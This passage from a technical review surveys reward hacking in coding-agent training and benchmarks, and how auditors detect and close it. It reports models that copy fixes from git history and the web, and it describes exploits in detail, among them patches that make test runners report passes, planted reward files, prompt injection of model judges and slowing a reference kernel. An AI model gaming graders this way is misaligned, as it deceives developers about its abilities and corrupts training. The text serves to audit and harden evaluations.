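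*Avalon-M1* reports that two collections of training tasks, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, shipped the full git history, including the maintainers' fixes. SWE-smith, which creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code, left each bug as an uncommitted change, so the agent could use git to see exactly what the bug had altered and restore the original code.

Tasks taken from public repositories also have their answers online. Xiaomi's report describes agents that downloaded the corrected source file, read the discussion of the original bug, or installed a newer release of the package they were supposed to repair and used it as an answer key. Of the 19 full rewards in SWE-rebench V2 that *Avalon-M1* examines, 11 came from network fetches.

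Tasks with generated data can leak their hidden inputs through a fixed random seed, the number from which a program derives its "random" values. If the generator and its seed are both in the container, the agent can rerun the generator to get those inputs, along with the answers if the generator computes them too. Drawing a new seed outside the container after the agent has submitted prevents this.

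### Models that copied the fix

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on the project's public issue tracker that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the git log and copying the maintainers' fixes. A quarter of 81.4% is about 20 points, but a clean rerun would probably lower the score by less than that, since the model could have solved some of those tasks itself.

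*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the AI developer Poolside found the problem during a training run. Its Laguna M.1 model gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of repository tasks, and reached about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The benchmark's containers held unpruned repository history. After Poolside pruned it, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, they tried package registries, web archives and another code host. Blocking GitHub was also awkward because the agent's set-up and the verifier needed it to install dependencies. An instruction not to copy from online solutions or other branches reduced the cheating in early tests but didn't end it.

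Xiaomi's case is harder to settle. Its team removed later commits, cut off the network and had a dedicated "hack agent" search the training environments for exploits. The team fixed what the agent found and repeated the search until it found no working exploit in any environment. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training. But outsiders found answers in the released environments. The evaluation company Vals AI titled its analysis *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*, and CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, place these leaks in the git logs. *Avalon-M1* reports a much lower count, with the implementation still on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, or about a fifth.

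Both counts may be right, because a commit can hold the fix without being on the main branch. A search of every branch, tag and leftover object would therefore find more leaks than a search of the main branch alone. Neither count shows that MiMo copied these fixes in training, or that Xiaomi trained on the environments in exactly the form it released. The 2% figure covers only the hacks that Xiaomi's grader confirmed, so copying may have been more common. The grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, but any copying it missed kept its reward.

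Closing the leaks doesn't stop models from looking for them. Gui gave eight models 20 tasks from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM), with three runs per task, in a container with pruned history and no network. Nearly every model searched for the fix, and at least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks. Typically, a model tried to solve the task, got stuck, and looked for later branches. It then read git's raw storage and finally searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the source. Gui also ran a ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a baseline, and it did nothing that Gui considers cheating. Gui believes the others learned the habit in training environments that leaked. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from these runs because Gui had no models with known training histories to compare.

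Sources define cheating differently. Gui treats a routine listing of the full commit history as honest work, even if it happens to show later commits. *AuraForge* (2026), a report on training coding agents in security, is stricter and counts viewing the reference implementation by any route as retrieval. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The auditor of a training harness has even less reason to ask about the model's motives, because an agent that finds the fix by accident earns the same reward as one that searched for it.

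### What happens to scores when access closes

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, gives the most detailed comparison. It comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor used a model to review 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without showing it which had passed. The review found that 63% of the successful trajectories had retrieved the fix. Across all the trajectories, 57% had taken it from the public web and 9% from git history. Cursor then replaced each repository's history with a single commit, blocked the network except for a list of package registries, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5 dropped more than 20 points to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

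Cursor changed both routes at once, so these drops don't measure the effect of the internet alone. NIST reports a narrower comparison by the company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers with search tools. Blocking only Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of these benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models rank, but its own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro, so the result is hard to dismiss as marketing. Jain adds that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that telling the model to work without stopping led to more attempts at hacking.

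The fall in score understates how often a harness rewards copying. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copies, the model copied the answer on about 55% of all the tasks (0.63 × 87.1). Its score fell by only 14 points, so it presumably solved around three-quarters of the tasks it had copied by itself once it had to. This estimate is rough, because a closed network can also hinder honest work, and the package registries that Cursor left open may hold newer releases that contain the fix. A leaderboard score would be off by about 14 points, but a training run with the same harness would have rewarded looking up the answer on more than half of the tasks.

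### When the agent can reach the scoring

SWE-bench applies the agent's patch inside a container and runs the tests in the same container. The harness restores known test files, but a patch can add a configuration file that the test runner loads automatically, and that file can make the runner report every test as passed. Wang and colleagues did this in nine lines. They derive eight classes of flaw from this and other reported cases.

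| Flaw class | Example | Missing boundary | Check that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent's code and tests share a container (SWE-bench Verified) | Between the agent's workspace and the grader's | Run the grader elsewhere, on a copy of the agent's output |
| Answers shipped with the test | A public repository holds all 5,000 questions with their answers (part of NetArena) | Between the agent and the reference | Keep answers off the agent's disk and block the sites that host them |
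| Code execution in the evaluator | The grader runs the submitted answer as Python code (AgentBench) | Between data and code | Read answers with a plain data parser and reject any in the wrong format |
| Prompt injection of a model judge | The answer goes straight into the judge's prompt (WebArena) | Between the answer and the judge's instructions | Mark off the answer, and compare verdicts with rule-based checks |
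| Weak string matching | One long answer full of numbers matches many tasks (WebArena) | Between mentioning an answer and giving it | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | A crash in the grader yields no score, and later code doesn't count that as failure (MLE-bench) | Between "no error" and "correct" | Count crashes as failures, and confirm that empty answers score zero |
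| Trusting untrusted output | The agent can write the reward file before the grader does (FrontierSWE) | Between the grader's evidence and the agent's | Recompute the result where the agent cannot write |
| Excessive permissions | The container runs with administrator rights and can control its host (AgentBench) | Between what the task needs and what the agent may do | Grant only the rights, folders and network hosts that the task needs |

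The classes overlap, so counts by class are approximate. For example, Wang and colleagues list the main flaw of SWE-bench Verified as trusted output in their results but as an isolation failure in their examples. An agent can exploit weak matching or a logic gap without touching the grader, because those are faults in the scoring rules.

The Agent-Eval Checklist turns these classes into 30 yes-or-no questions. Six cover isolation, including the separation in the table, whether scoring files are read-only, whether the harness verifies its own scripts before running them, and whether file permissions keep the agent and grader apart when they have to share a machine. Four cover the handling of submitted data, including the use of a restricted interpreter for any answer the grader must execute. Five cover model judges, which should return fixed fields and assess specific claims instead of whole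 trajectories. Another five cover scoring, including whether the scorer's own tests contain wrong answers that resemble right ones. Three cover evaluation logic, such as whether the code ever calls the validation functions it imports. Five cover permissions, and auditors should answer these for each task instead of applying one lenient default. The last two call for an attack on the whole pipeline and a review of the scoring code in which the reviewer asks of each input, "what if the agent controlled this?"

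A person with this checklist has to start again for every new benchmark and every revision. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, a program that has a coding agent (Claude Code, in their experiments) do the audit in three stages:

1. *Mapping trust boundaries.* The agent reads the benchmark's code to find the scoring functions, the task files and the environment in which attempts run. It notes each point where the grader takes in something that the attempting model controls.
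2. *Scanning for flaws.* It goes through the eight classes with the help of programs that search code for risky patterns. It records each flaw with the file and line, a severity level and the tasks affected.
3. *Building a confirming exploit.* It writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point and improves it until it scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit may use only information that a model could observe during a normal run and actions that a model could take.

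BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, and scored under 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task produced the high scores. In the audit by Zhong, Bercovich and their colleagues, blind attackers working task by task had hacked 13 or 14 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. BenchJack hacked nearly all 89 because the tasks share a harness design that lets the agent reach the grader.

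These results show which exploits a harness would accept, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would find them. BenchJack read the grader's source code before writing an exploit, whereas a model in training has to find the same flaw by trial and error unless the source is in its container. One attack on WebArena uses a stand-in model that answers as both the agent and the judge, which a model in training could hardly arrange. BenchJack itself also identified the 219 flaws, and running the ten exploits confirms only the flaws they use. Wang and colleagues later pair BenchJack with a second agent that patches the flaws BenchJack exploits.

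Newer benchmarks can be better protected. Rajan asked an attacker specifically to attack the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1. One attack got around Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but none passed by altering the test runner, the reward file or the stored output.

Training environments have the same flaws as benchmarks. *Avalon-M1* reports a test runner that read back a reward file the agent could plant, and several environments with the hidden tests mounted where the agent could find them. Those environments now copy the tests into a randomly named directory when the agent submits, and delete them afterwards. But a background process that the agent left running could still find the tests during grading. The *Maco-RL* harness isolates protected test files and restores them so that an agent's edits don't affect the score.

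### Inspecting one repository task

Suppose an auditor is checking the container for the `days_in_month` task, in which the agent must add the missing leap-year rule and submit the function in its final message. She starts the container with the same user account, files and network settings that the agent will have. She audits the image that the training run will use, because the image and the script that builds it can differ. For example, Adams and colleagues found that the published images of the SWE-PolyBench benchmark were clean, although the code for building them still left the fix in the history.

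She then lists what must not leak: the line of the reference fix that handles century years, the names and expected values of the three tests, and how the grader records the reward.

1. **Files.** She searches the whole disk for the century rule, which includes the expression `year % 400`. One hit is an installed copy of the project that someone built with the fix applied, so she removes it. She also deletes the project's compiled files, which a text search can miss, and rebuilds them from the base commit. Another hit is Python's own `calendar` module, which contains the same rule. She leaves that alone, because any programmer may use the standard library, and an agent that does so has done the task.

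2. **History.** She lists uncommitted changes, branches, tags, remote pointers and the reflog. No later branch exists, but a tag for the project's next release leads to the fix. She deletes the tag and then has git search every stored object, including those no pointer leads to. An ordinary text search of git's folder would find nothing, since git compresses what it stores. The fix is still there. The clean-up that Superconductor, a software company, describes for its own benchmark would remove it: keep the history up to the base commit, delete all other pointers, expire the reflog and prune whatever is left over. Cursor's single-commit repository is simpler and safer, but the agent then loses the earlier history that an engineer would consult.

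3. **Network.** From the agent's account she tries to open the project's public page, and the connection fails. The package registry works, however, and offers the next release with the corrected function. She replaces it with a local store that holds only the dependencies the task needs, in fixed versions.

4. **Feedback.** She submits the broken function unchanged and reads everything that comes back. The message names the failing test and prints the expected value, 29. That would help an agent with several submissions to build the lookup table, so she cuts the message down to pass or fail.

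5. **Scoring.** She lists everything the grader reads, loads or runs after the agent stops. Test files are the obvious items, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, also lists runner configuration, dependency versions, timeouts, retries and the selection of tests among the things agents alter. She tries to change each one from the agent's account, using harmless markers, and then grades the broken function. One marker turns up in the grader's log, so the grader is loading a file that the agent can write. She moves grading to a new container that receives only the function from the final message.

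6. **The submitted code.** The function still has to run somewhere, and if it runs in the same process as the tests, it can change them. She has the grader call it in a separate process under a restricted account, pass in a year and a month, and take back a single number. The comparison with 30, 28 and 29 happens outside that process.

After each repair, she rebuilds the image, repeats the searches and grades two controls. The reference fix must pass, to confirm that the clean-up didn't remove anything the tests need, and the original function must fail.

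## Scoring bugs: testing the checker itself

The smallest useful test of a checker is to run it on the reference fix and the unrepaired function, but this shows only that it can return both verdicts. It doesn't show how the checker handles an answer that is nearly right, right but in an unusual format, or wrong in a field that the scoring code never reads. Testers can examine these cases as they would with any other program, by giving the checker inputs whose correct results they already know. The inputs are finished attempts, so most of this testing needs neither an agent nor a training run.

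Most parts of a checker can fail both by accepting wrong answers and by rejecting correct ones. The middle column of this table draws mainly on Ray's list of bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, usually written in JSON, a text format made of named fields.

| Part of the checker | Wrong work it may accept | Correct work it may reject |
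|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | A response whose first number is right but whose final answer is wrong | A response that quotes the old code before the corrected code |
| Numeric tolerance | A wrong value close to the right one | A correctly rounded value |
| Format parsing | A tool call that gives one field twice, with different values | A fraction where the stored answer is a decimal |
| Choice of fields to read | A tool call with the right field names and the wrong values | A tool call with a harmless optional field |
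| Choice of output to read | A program that prints the expected result but returns something else | A program that returns the right result and also prints a warning |
| Time limit | An endless loop, if the scoring code doesn't count a timeout as a failure | A correct but slow program |
| Model judge | Text that confuses the judge | A right answer worded unlike the reference |

Such bugs can hide in ordinary code. For example, the rule "reject the answer if it differs from the stored value by more than 0.01" accepts NaN ("not a number"), which programs use to mark missing or undefined values. This happens because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The rule "accept the answer if it differs by at most 0.01" rejects NaN, even though it looks equivalent.

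### Fuzzing with labelled answers

Fuzzing means testing a program with many generated inputs, including malformed ones. Ray adapts it to reward checkers:

1. Write a few simple tasks with known answers, such as sums, requests to schedule an event, or Python functions that reverse a string.
2. Generate attempts at each task by kind of mutation, and label each attempt right or wrong when generating it. For a sum, the kinds include two contradictory final answers, a missing answer marker, a slightly wrong decimal and an equivalent fraction.
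3. Run a loose checker and a strict checker on every attempt, and save both verdicts.
4. Inspect the attempts that the loose checker accepts and the strict one rejects.
5. Add a check that targets those attempts, then repeat the process with new mutations, so that the repair doesn't just fit the old ones.

Ray ran this ten times for each kind of task, each time with a different sample of attempts:

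| Task | Attempts per run | Wrong attempts | False-positive rate, loose checker | False-positive rate, strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 200 | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

Ray wrote the loose checkers for the study and deliberately put bugs in them, so the high rates do not describe harnesses in use. The zeros do not describe them either, because the strict checker checks for the kinds of mistake that the fuzzer generates. The strict checker is also only a stand-in for the truth. The confidence intervals are narrow (0.824 to 0.841 for mathematics), but they cover only the variation between samples from one pool of generated attempts.

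The breakdown by repair is more useful to someone with a checker to fix. For tool calls, Ray started with a checker that looks only for the required field names and added one check at a time:

| Check added | Wrong calls accepted, of 500 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (required field names only) | 437 | 0.874 |
| The tool's name | 374 | 0.748 |
| The values of the fields | 187 | 0.374 |
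| No unexpected fields | 124 | 0.248 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 | 0.124 |
| Nothing outside the JSON object | 0 | 0 |

Checking the values helped most, but that ranking probably comes from the makeup of the test set. The fuzzer uses eight kinds of mutation, and every drop is close to a multiple of 62.5, an eighth of the 500 calls. The value check seems to cover three kinds of mutation, while each of the other checks seems to cover one. If a model in training mostly made duplicate-field mistakes, the duplicate check would matter most.

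The order of the checks also affects how useful each one looks. In mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28, out of 120. A check for contradictory answers then removed none, and a tighter numeric comparison removed the remaining 28. For code, the time limit came last and removed none because no false positives remained. Its main purpose is to stop endless loops from stalling the run, a benefit that the false-positive rate doesn't measure.

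Ray also tested whether reward alone is enough to find the bugs. A simple search picked answer templates from a fixed pool, kept those that scored well and altered them. With the loose mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.967, although the strict checker accepted only 15.4% of the final answers. When the strict checker supplied the reward, both figures were 76.2%. The search used no language model, so these results don't predict what a training run would do, but they show that a process with no access to the checker's code can settle on answers that exploit its bugs.

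### A checker that reads less

The tool-call and code attempts in the fuzzing runs were all wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score. When Ray replayed 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, an open-source validator, it accepted none of them, but only because it could not parse any. Ray therefore reports coverage, the share of attempts that a checker can parse, and treats this result as a failure to handle the format.

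The mathematics replay is a less obvious case. Ray also ran a checker built on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, on the same 100 answers, ten of which math-verify had wrongly accepted. The SymPy checker accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the 60 wrong ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for math-verify.

The fall in accepted answers from 50 to 40 removed exactly the ten wrong ones, so it did no harm, though Ray counts it among the drawbacks of strictness. The fall in coverage is more worrying, because the SymPy checker would presumably reject even a correct answer if it was written in a format the checker could not read. All 24 answers it could not read in this replay happened to be wrong, so rejecting them did no harm here. A tester can check for this problem by including correct answers in every format that the task's instructions allow.

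### Corrupting the reference output

Fuzzing a grader requires wrong answers, which Rajan generated for tasks that produce data files by corrupting the correct output. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce scientific outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A program took the reference solution's output and scaled the values, added noise, shuffled rows, cut the file short, filled columns with a constant, or inserted NaN or infinite values. It then ran each corrupted copy through the task's real grader. Rajan tested 780 corruptions on 40 tasks, and none required a language model to write.

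Thirty-five graders accepted no outputs that were clearly wrong beyond their stated precision, and five were too loose. One was supposed to check tables of optimum locations but checked only the number of rows and the minimum value, so it gave full reward to a table whose locations were all NaN. The other four accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond the stated precision.

Rajan's one-shot attacks, in which a model tried to pass the grader without doing the task, had failed on all five. A separate attacking agent, with up to an hour per task, also failed on the four it finished. An attacker looks for a shortcut, and the table grader offered little of one because an agent would still have had to find the correct minimum values. Mutation starts from a finished solution and spoils one part of it, so it reveals parts that the grader doesn't check. In training, such a grader would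 give full reward for three-quarters of the job, teaching the model that the last part doesn't matter even though the model hadn't cheated.

A loose tolerance is sometimes justified. One of the five graders accepted a map of magnetic susceptibility with every value multiplied by 1.34. The usual methods for computing these maps tend to underestimate the values, so a fair grader has to allow some error of scale, and Rajan left specialists to decide how much. The repaired versions of the other four graders accept the reference and reject every listed corruption.

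### When a model judges the text

Some outputs, such as an email to a colleague, can be worded correctly in many ways, so checkers often pass free text to a language model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks whose verifier uses the model for only a small part of the checking.

Annotators record the actions that a successful agent must take to change something on the simulated phone, such as sending an email or adding a calendar entry. The verifier first confirms that the agent used the same tools the same number of times. It then matches each recorded action with one of the agent's and checks that each action comes after those it depends on. Fields with one right value, such as the identifier of the email to answer, must match exactly, which is called a "hard" check. The judge gives only flexible text a "soft" check. The verifier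 ignores reading and searching, so the agent can explore freely.

The soft check still failed when Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning. Search tasks were vulnerable because the only action to verify is the final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted it. In their example, the agent was supposed to name the contact with the most calendar events, but it sent a long chain of nested conditions that contained no answer. In later experiments, they stopped the exploit by adding another soft check that judged the message's style regardless of the task. Froger and colleagues don't report error rates from before and after this fix.

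To test the verifier for both false passes and false failures, they altered the recorded correct actions in ways that should either preserve or destroy a success, then compared the verdicts with what they expected. For example, answering the wrong email should turn a pass into a fail, while swapping two independent actions should change nothing. These tests are quick to rerun after every edit to the verifier. But they catch only mistakes that somebody thought of, and would probably not have included a message full of template code. The altered sequences also may not resemble anything an agent would do.

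For that reason they also labelled 450 real trajectories by hand. Of the trajectories the verifier passed, 99% were real successes (a precision of 0.99), and it rejected about one success in 20 (a recall of 0.95). A judge that received all the actions and criteria in a single prompt had a precision of only 0.53, so nearly half of its passes were wrong. Both used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so the gain came from giving the model less to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, precision was 0.98 but recall fell to 0.89. The prompts had been tuned on Llama, so a developer who switches to a newer judge should probably repeat the hand-labelled test.

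The trajectories came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the 0.99 doesn't carry over to a model trained against this verifier.

The verifier also produces one kind of false negative by design. If the recorded solution uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same text through Messages, the verifier fails the agent. Froger and colleagues accept this because they expect the instructions to make clear which app to use, so the task writer has to prevent this error.

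### Tests that reject correct solutions

False negatives are easy to overlook, because when a checker rejects a correct answer, the model looks weak. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

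In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import `get_annotation`, the maintainers' name for their helper function. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another one fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A task from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the maintainers' change fixed three, and the tests check all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

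Rajan measures how often tests accept wrong solutions, and describes OpenAI's 59.4% as measuring the reverse error, where tests reject correct ones. The 59.4% also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362.

Over-strict tests are easier to pass for a model that remembers the original code or its documentation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Using such tests as a reward would favour recalling the maintainers' code over solving the problem.

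OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its own repository and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

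That estimate includes both kinds of error. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The agents identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Subtracting these leaves 23 to 25% of tasks where the tests were too strict, or the prompt left out requirements or was misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a similar range from one person's audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

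When every attempt at an impossible task fails, the task produces no training update and only wastes computing time. But if one attempt cheats successfully, it becomes the only pass in its group and receives the largest possible advantage, and no honest attempt can ever match it. A filter that discards tasks with no passes would remove most impossible tasks but keep those on which some attempt had cheated.

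### Comparing the parts of a task

OpenAI's reviews needed several engineers for every task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that looks for the same kinds of fault. It gives a language model the task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment configuration, and asks the model to find contradictions among them. It also runs ordinary code checks. Each finding comes with a severity, a confidence score and the lines that support it, and an expert decides whether it is real.

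The faults BenchGuard finds are often visible only when two parts of a task are compared. One instruction in ScienceAgentBench, a collection of 102 data-analysis tasks, asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules. The grading script searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Another instruction names one data file, while the reference solution reads a different one. Nine subject experts had helped validate the benchmark, but its creators confirmed these two defects and ten others that BenchGuard reported.

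Those 12 confirmations show that BenchGuard finds real faults, but not how many it misses, because they all came from its own reports. A second experiment tested this on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently reviewed the tasks and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues, and five models running BenchGuard together identified 20 (83.3%). Auditing all 50 tasks cost under $15. It is less clear how many of the remaining reports were false alarms, since the experts may have missed some defects.

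Running a task can reveal defects that are missed by reading its parts. For example, a tolerance may look reasonable until the grader rejects a correct result whose rows are in another order. When Tu and colleagues added agents' solutions and grading logs to the material, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 confirmed ScienceAgentBench defects instead of ten. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by using an auditing agent that can inspect files, execute code and look inside containers. The audit covered 168 benchmarks and, according to Rajan's summary, flagged more than a quarter of their tasks.

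### Proving that a task is impossible

A model's opinion that a task is broken is only as good as the model. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to replace the opinion with a proof that nobody has to take on trust. They call a task conflicted if no program can satisfy both its description and its tests. Suppose the description for `days_in_month` asks for the century exception, under which 1900 was not a leap year, but a careless test expects 29 days for February 1900. SpecGuard would handle the task as follows:

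1. One agent reads the description and the code, with the tests hidden, and writes the intended behaviour as an executable specification in Lean. Hiding the tests matters because the agent might otherwise copy their mistake.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third agent connects the two, so that the inputs of each test go into the specification. For February 1900 the specification gives 28, and the test demands 29.
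4. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, confirms the mismatch by computing both sides.

In symbols, with *D* for the description and *T* for the tests, the claim is

$$\neg \exists f.\ \widehat{\mathrm{Spec}}_D(f) \land \widehat{\mathrm{Test}}_T(f)$$

Each certificate is a Lean proof that no program *f* satisfies both the specification generated from the description and the translated tests. Lean guarantees that the two translations contradict each other, but not that either is faithful to the original. Biyani and Dvijotham had 60 of the certificates checked by hand, and 52 were faithful.

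Claude Fable 5 had the best detection rate, 72.8%, on SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the description. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most proofs, for 51.1% of the tasks. The baseline was a simpler method in which the same model reads the task and gives its verdict by a majority of five votes.

| Method (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Conflict found | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
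|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | about 57% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Majority of five model verdicts | about 60% | 39.8% | none | 2.3% |

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard clears just over a fifth as many broken tasks as the simpler voting method. The difference comes entirely from tasks that SpecGuard marks inconclusive. Voting finds slightly more conflicts and raises fewer false alarms, but SpecGuard provides a proof for most of its findings and sets doubtful tasks aside instead of clearing them. If the training set has tasks to spare, an auditor can drop the inconclusive third or send it to a person, whereas broken tasks that the vote clears go into the training run.

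Real conflicts were harder for SpecGuard to detect than manufactured ones. It identified nine of the 22 real conflicts that the researchers collected from recent GitHub projects, and gave a proof for eight of those nine.

Many over-strict tests also fall outside its definition. A program with a helper named `get_annotation` satisfies both the description and the tests of the diagram task, and a program that repairs all three faults in `nthroot_mod` does the same for the SymPy task. Neither task is contradictory, but their tests require something that an honest solver has no way of knowing. SpecGuard's correct verdict for such tasks is "inconclusive", so finding them still takes a reviewer, human or model, who compares the tests' requirements with the description.

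## Repairing a harness without rejecting correct work

The tests for `days_in_month` accept a lookup table that gives June 31 days. An auditor could fix this by comparing the submitted function with Python's own `calendar` module on a few hundred random months, which rejects the faulty table and accepts correct functions of any design. Rejecting every function that contains a lookup table would also block the exploit, but it would reject an honest solution that keeps the ordinary month lengths in a list and adds a day in leap years, which is how many programmers would write it.

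A repaired harness must reject the exploit and still accept correct solutions, including unusual ones. Rerunning the exploit shows whether it meets the first condition. The second has to be tested on a sample, because nobody can list every correct solution. The reference solution alone is often too small a sample, though it is the obvious choice.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues, whose blind attacks found 323 hackable terminal tasks, automate repair with three language-model agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. Before the loop starts, the solver attempts the unmodified task up to four times, and the researchers leave out tasks it can't solve. Each round then has three steps:

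1. *Attack.* The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It has three attempts, and the later ones can draw on the records of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust against this hacker.
2. *Patch.* The fixer reads the successful attack and the verifier's code, then edits a copy of the verifier to block the attack. It may also decide that the "attack" was a legitimate solution, in which case nothing changes.
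3. *Validate.* The solver attempts the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

The next round attacks the patched version, and the loop runs for up to ten rounds. It repeats because blocking one exploit often leaves others open, as in the virtual-display task.

Zhong and colleagues give a weak hacker two things to help it find more exploits. The first is the verifier's source code, which a model in training normally can't read. This helped in KernelBench, a benchmark where models write graphics processor programs, called kernels, that must produce the same output as a reference program but run faster. The reward is the reference's running time divided by the submission's. A hacker that had read this formula raised the ratio by slowing down the reference. It located the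 reference in memory and made it do unnecessary matrix multiplications before each timed call, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Attackers without the source code didn't find this trick in 49 attempts at the same task.

The other addition is a shared repository of fixes. When a fixer repairs code that many tasks use, it adds the change to the repository, and the fixers for other tasks merge it. After a run on all 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks, the verifier for the first task contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

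### Why one benchmark held and the other leaked

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the result by telling a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out exploits they had collected from published reports. On KernelBench, the success rate across 133 attacks fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%.

Much of the difference comes from how the two benchmarks are built. First-level KernelBench tasks all use the same verifier, so attacks on 100 tasks helped harden one program. Terminal-Bench tasks each have their own tests, and the pool can improve only the standard code around them. The documented exploits also differ. Human researchers devised all eight for Terminal-Bench, which hijack the environment or the software it depends on. Zhong and colleagues say agents currently miss some of the creative steps in such exploits, and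 the loop can't repair flaws that its hacker doesn't find. The repairs did better against attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised by itself, which succeeded in 17% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, down from 39%.

Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the verifier. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times with `shred` so that nobody can recover it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

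The 0% on KernelBench is also a weaker result than it appears. The researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier, so the stronger model had no chance to adapt to the repairs. The loop's own hacker did have that chance, and it was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds, including rounds that only merged fixes from the pool.

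On Terminal-Bench, the repairs reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 76.1% to 65.2%. For a task in which the agent has to debug a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients with a reference. The test stopped attackers from faking a convergence message, but it also failed honest solvers who had added regularisation, a common technique that changes the gradients.

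### Validation with only the reference

For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by running the reference solution in place of the solver. The task instructions show submissions that use `load_inline`, PyTorch's standard function for compiling a custom kernel, but the reference never calls it. When the fixer blocked `load_inline` along with the exploits, the reference still passed, so the loop kept the patch. By the eighth round, the verifier rejected both every attack in the test set and every honest submission.

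In round 11, a fixer happened to try its own `load_inline` solution, saw it fail and narrowed the block. With the narrower block, 94% of Gemini's honest submissions passed, but only 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's did. The broad block returned from other tasks in the next two rounds, because the shared pool spreads bad repairs as readily as good ones.

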